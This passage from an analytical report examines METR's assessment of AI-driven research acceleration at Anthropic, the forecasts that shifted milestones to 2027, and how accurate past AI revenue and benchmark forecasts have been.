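| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | Anthropic's records | reanalyze the scores, but not test the models |
| Growth in training compute | Anthropic's records | rule it out as the cause of the faster pace |
| Staff's own speed-up, about 12-fold in October | informal Slack polls | treat it as very loose evidence |
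| Share of the acceleration due to AI, about 80% | METR's judgment | form a view from records and interviews |
| Split of computing power between capabilities and safety | planned check of Anthropic's data | nothing, because Anthropic dropped the check |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks on them. Outsiders can check even less, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and could disclose where redactions affected its findings.

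The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the capability index (AECI). METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

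Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks the public models alone could support a different account, in which Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on models that only Anthropic can test.

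In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report. The private version also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public statement was defensible, but a forecaster couldn't have known from it how close Anthropic was to that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

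### How the forecasts moved to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved all their forecasts for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, into 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

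The forecasters began by separating AI's contribution from other causes. They estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is close to what simple arithmetic gives, since 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. They then ran several extrapolations:

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 | METR's estimate from Anthropic's data | February 2027 |
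| Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capability index | estimated acceleration, and in one version staff self-reports | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation | a graph that Anthropic published | late 2027 |
| Labor speed-up | staff self-reports | mid-2028 |

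Filtering means running the model many times with different parameters and keeping only the runs that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, that result had a chance of less than 4%. The filtered forecast therefore comes from runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and if METR's estimate is wrong, the filter keeps the wrong runs. Requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well makes the dates later, because it removes many of the fastest runs.

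The range in METR's analysis matters much more here than a steady bias in the index would. If Anthropic's version had always scored its models 10% too high, the growth rates before and after October 2025 would rise by the same proportion, leaving their ratio at 1.9. The next table shows the effect of a different ratio, or of a smaller share for AI. The last column gives how long four years of progress at the old pace would take with no further acceleration.

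| Pace compared with before | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% | Time for four years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 3.6 years |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 2.1 years |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 | 1.4 years |

AI's share matters because AI-driven acceleration can compound, as better models speed up work on the next ones. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

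### The dispute over what caused the acceleration

Doubling overall progress would require researchers' work to speed up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if compute growth hasn't changed, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

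That match is the weakest part of the case. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if the speed-up were even 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models, and doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3, enough to accelerate overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison isn't exact, because the answers leave out what GPT-5.2 itself contributes.

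Tadepalli's other objection concerns how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. In its public findings, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up software progress by a factor of 1.37 and overall progress by 1.24. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for faster growth in experimental compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

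This objection is a good reason to doubt the 80%, although outsiders can't tell how much experimental compute grew. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing its experimental compute over time. If AI's share were lower, the case for dates in 2027 would be weaker even if Anthropic had doubled its pace, because money and chips limit how fast experimental compute can grow.

### Which figure matters to which model?

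None of these methods uses a user count, so a company could overstate its users severalfold without directly changing any of the dates. The November methods don't extrapolate revenue either, so a dispute over gross and net sales wouldn't affect them. But they depend heavily on data from inside Anthropic.

| Method | Company figures that matter | Effect of a steady error | Effect of an error in growth or definition |
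|---|---|---|---|
| You and Bye's extrapolation | combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4 months for a factor of 1.4 | 1.5 to 4 years in the cases above |
| AI Futures Project, revenue | run rate of the leading developer | about 5 months for a factor of 2 | more than 2 years between the growth rates above |
| AI Futures Project, coding speed-up | surveys of Anthropic's staff | 5 months for a factor of 2 in U − 1 | 1 year if the doubling time is 2 months instead of 5 |
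| METR's February model | growth in computing power | none | 1 to 2 years for a factor of 2 in yearly growth |
| AI Futures Project, November | Anthropic's benchmark scores and research data | little, if it affects old and new scores alike | potentially years, through the estimated pace and AI's share of it |

The effect of an error depends heavily on how a model uses the figure, as OpenAI's mistaken run rate of $70 billion shows. The mistake would have made no difference to a method that follows only the leading developer, because Anthropic's run rate was higher, at about $71 billion at the end of September. Adding the $70 billion to Anthropic's revenue in You and Bye's calculation, with growth still set at threefold, would have brought the date forward by less than two months. The mistake would have mattered most in a model that calculated OpenAI's growth from the figure. The mistaken figure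 implied 4.9-fold yearly growth, at which a 1,000-fold increase would take 4.3 years, compared with 6.1 years at the correct rate of 3.1.

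## How accurate have forecasts of these figures been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI revenue, sometimes by almost half, but have predicted results on many tests of ability more accurately. The best-documented case is a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran with researchers at the AI Futures Project from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report 421 respondents, whom they recruited through a mailing list, X and their own networks.

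The 317 people who answered the revenue question gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. This underestimate is surprising because one would expect the survey's respondents to overestimate AI companies' revenue, if anything. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

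| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
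| Combined run rate of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

The medians make the benchmark forecasts look slightly better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported FrontierMath score of about 25%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and combining the two groups produced the nearly perfect overall median of 40%. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain 57% as large as the one models went on to make. Their revenue forecasts were only slightly worse, with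 an expected rise 44% as large as the actual one.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

### How much did the old baseline matter?

The organizers gave respondents starting revenue figures that totaled $4.7 billion. The $3.6 billion figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and the company's revenue had grown to about $5.5 billion by December. With Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, a correct starting total would have been roughly $6.4 billion.

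The median forecast was 3.4 times the total that respondents saw. How much of the $14.4 billion miss the old baseline explains depends on what they meant by that multiple:

| Assumption about respondents | Forecast if they had started from $6.4 billion | Share of the miss explained |
|---|---|---|
| They expected 3.4-fold growth in 2025 | $21.8 billion | 40% |
| They expected threefold growth in 2025 | $19.2 billion | 22% |
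| They noticed the August date and expected 3.4-fold growth over 16 months | $16 billion | none |

Epoch AI uses the second assumption, because many of the respondents who explained their reasoning expected growth of two to three times a year. In all three cases, most of the error came from underestimating growth. The companies' combined run rate rose 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than almost anyone in the survey expected.

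Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, later realized that she had made this mistake. She recalls in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she predicted $17 billion. That was close to the companies' full-year revenue, but the survey had asked about annualized revenue. Accounts published since then put 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion for OpenAI and nearly $4.6 billion for Anthropic, or about $17.6 billion together. Cotra doubts that the confusion lowered her forecast, because she thinks she just multiplied the organizers' baseline by a growth factor. Epoch found that only two of the respondents' 33 written explanations were clearly about full-year revenue.

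The organizers told respondents that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025, which implied a better forecast than the one respondents made. If OpenAI's revenue tripled during the year, as it had in 2024, its December run rate would be about 1.6 times the year's total, or more than $18 billion. That is higher than the median forecast for all three companies combined.

Another small group made the same mistake. The seven forecasters who answered the same question in Metaculus' *OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) gave a median of $15.7 billion.

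### Right about revenue, wrong about other things

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came much closer on revenue. It gave its fictional leading AI company a run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

The other predictions for 2025 did less well when the AI Futures Project graded them in February 2026. The forecasters had expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. They also concluded that AI had been speeding up software research less in early 2025 than they had thought, which put that measure behind schedule too.

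The group estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the pace the scenario predicted. Its average across categories was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% in their forecasts. Part of the increase may come from their dropping some older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. A milestone that the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would arrive in about December 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2027 at 75%.

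Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company reaches a run rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic passed the revenue figure by the end of July. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, and Forlini reports that its shares now trade 45% above that price, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion, a little short of the prediction. Lifland and colleagues considered public concern about AI their biggest error. They also judged that the scenario's account of mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and prioritizes building up computing power, had not come true.

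Cotra's two years of forecasts show the same disconnect between revenue and ability. For 2025 she overestimated almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026 she forecast that the three companies would have a combined run rate of $110 billion in December, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $131 billion by the end of October, so her median was somewhat low but much closer than the year before.

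This time she underestimated what the models could do. She had expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within two months, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but were still far from being able to organize a wedding.

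A second AI Digest survey will provide a larger test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and the organizers can't grade it until the year ends.

### When would Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

In February 2026, Epoch AI forecast when Anthropic's run rate would pass OpenAI's. It fitted a steady growth rate to each company's figures since they first reached $1 billion, which gave growth of 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times a year for Anthropic. The two trends met at about $43 billion in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

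Epoch had reasons to think this date might be too early. In its newsletter, it called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". There was also some statistical evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold since July 2025, which would have moved the crossing to December.

The forecast date was too late. Anthropic's run rate rose from $19 billion in early March to more than $30 billion on 6 April, according to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information. Peers argued in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that Anthropic was already ahead, but Albergotti disputed this that week.

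Anthropic was growing so fast that the disagreement over how to count revenue hardly affects the date its run rate passed OpenAI's. A smooth curve through Anthropic's reported run rates puts that date around 23 March using each company's own method, a few days later if both count net revenue, and around 12 April if both count gross revenue and OpenAI gets the full $8 billion adjustment. The choice of definition therefore moves the date by about three weeks, whereas Epoch's central forecast was four to five months late, though the actual date was well within its forecast interval.

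Quarterly revenue is less open to dispute. According to Park (2026), Anthropic first passed OpenAI on that measure in the second quarter, by almost $5 billion. Adding $2 billion to OpenAI's revenue to account for partner sales would still leave it behind.

Almost all of Epoch's error came from Anthropic. OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion by mid-August, close to the $43 billion the trend implied, but Anthropic's had already passed $65 billion at the end of July.

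### The companies' own projections

Anthropic has repeatedly underestimated its own growth, even though a company can see its sales every day and so should be able to forecast them better than outsiders can. Anthropic's 2025 projections below come from The Information, and the projection for its 2026 revenue comes from Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*.

| Projection | Projected | Outcome | Outcome divided by projection |
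|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 revenue (made in September 2024) | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue, base case | $2 billion | nearly $4.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue, optimistic case | $4 billion | nearly $4.6 billion | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, 2026 revenue | up to $18 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | at least 1.8 |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of July 2026 | more than $50 billion | more than $65 billion | about 1.3 |
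| Anthropic, run rate at the end of 2026 | $32 billion | $81 billion by the end of October | 2.5 so far |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November 2026 | about $62 billion | about $50 billion | 0.8 |

The July projection was much closer than the one for the end of 2026, probably because Anthropic made it only a few months ahead. The $62 billion figure for OpenAI follows from the report that it was about 20% below internal expectations.

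OpenAI's shortfall also depends on which plan one uses. Early in 2026 the company was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times, according to Epoch AI. If that meant full-year revenue, the target was about $29 billion. OpenAI should take in roughly that much in the last three quarters alone, if its run rate stays near $50 billion through December. It therefore beat its early budget and then missed the higher targets it set as sales grew.

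For Anthropic, a simple trend did much better than the company's plan. The trend of tenfold growth would take its run rate from $9 billion to $90 billion at the end of 2026, only 11% above the October figure. For OpenAI, the trend did worse than the plan. Growth of 3.4 times, in line with the trend, would have put its run rate at about $73 billion by the end of the year, while the company's planned growth of 2.2 times gives $47 billion, close to the latest figure. A forecaster who always trusted company plans, or always trusted trends, would have been badly wrong about one of the two companies.

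Incentives may explain some of the pattern. A company can look good by giving investors a cautious projection and then beating it, and Anthropic had an even lower "conservative" goal of $28 billion for the end of 2026. OpenAI was trying to raise money in the autumn, which gave it a reason to project a high number. But the pattern comes from only two companies, and the public knows only the projections that leaked.

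Even the optimistic projections for later years may prove too low. In July 2025, The Information noted that OpenAI and Anthropic together hoped for as much as $85 billion of revenue in 2027. If both keep their latest run rates through December, their combined 2026 revenue will be about $88 billion, exceeding that projection a year early.

### Who decides whether a forecast was right?

Whoever settles a forecast about a private company usually has to rely on a number from the company or its investors. The survey question was about "publicly reported" run rates. A similar question about OpenAI's run rate at the end of September 2026 would have been settled at $70 billion on 30 September but at $50 billion on 8 October.

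Companies can also change in ways that the question didn't cover. After the survey closed, xAI bought the social network X, whose revenue has little to do with AI models, so Binksmith and colleagues said they would estimate xAI's AI revenue themselves. It is unclear what estimate they used. Later figures for OpenAI ($21.4 billion) and Anthropic (about $9 billion) add up to the published total of $30.4 billion without xAI, so they either left xAI out or used a lower figure for OpenAI.

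The survey had the same problem with capability. Four questions were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, such as the level for help with biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the system for assigning those levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would mark the biological weapons question as ambiguous, but it was counted as a yes in the final results. A forecaster could have judged the models correctly and still lost points because OpenAI had changed its categories.

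Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to settle because outsiders can run the benchmarks, but company figures matter for them too. OpenAI's own test of o3 produced the FrontierMath score of about 25% that raised forecasts at the end of 2024. The highest score for o3 in Epoch AI's results was 18.7%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts are harder still to grade, because the verdict depends almost entirely on whose revenue is counted. The former OpenAI researcher argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI revenue and investment would grow very quickly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges AI revenue to be well behind the run rate of about $100 billion that he sketched, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. But an estimate cited by You and Bye put the whole generative AI industry at $175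 billion in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by August. No single AI developer is known to have reached $100 billion yet.

Aschenbrenner also expected yearly investment in AI to reach about $1 trillion by 2027. That forecast remains open until the end of 2027, and grading it will require deciding which data centers, power plants and chip factories count as AI investment. He runs an investment fund with a stake in Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in others sharing his optimism. This is a reason to examine his assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

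Question writers could avoid many of these disputes by specifying recognized revenue from filed accounts. Those questions would take longer to resolve, and for now the method works for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

### Forecasting errors and reporting errors

To show which kind of error is larger, the table puts both on the same scale by dividing the larger figure by the smaller one in each case.

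| Source of the difference | Kind of error | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rates compared with its filed revenue, first nine months of 2026 | reporting | 1.02 |
| Anthropic's sales counted gross instead of net | reporting | 1.06 to 1.11 |
| OpenAI's sales counted gross instead of net, April 2026 | reporting | up to 1.33 |
| OpenAI's supposed $70 billion run rate | reporting | 1.4 |
| Year-end run rate mistaken for the year's revenue, 2025 | misreading | 1.7 |
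| *AI 2027* on OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | forecasting | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's plan for November 2026 | forecasting | 1.25 |
| Survey median for 2025 | forecasting | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's plan for the end of 2026 | forecasting | at least 2.5 |

The largest forecasting errors are bigger than any of the reporting errors, and they arose within about a year. They can also compound, unlike a steady difference between gross and net revenue. The survey's median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth when the true figure was 4.8, which is too low by a factor of 1.4. Repeating that error every year would make a forecast too low by a factor of 2 after two years and 2.7 after three.

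For the most accurate forecasts, though, the size of the error depends as much on how revenue is defined as on the forecast itself. *AI 2027* was 10% too low if OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was $20 billion, and 16% too low if it was the $21.4 billion reported later. If OpenAI had counted partner sales gross, and this had added a third to the run rate as it did in April 2026, the run rate would have been about $28 billion and the forecast more than a third too low.
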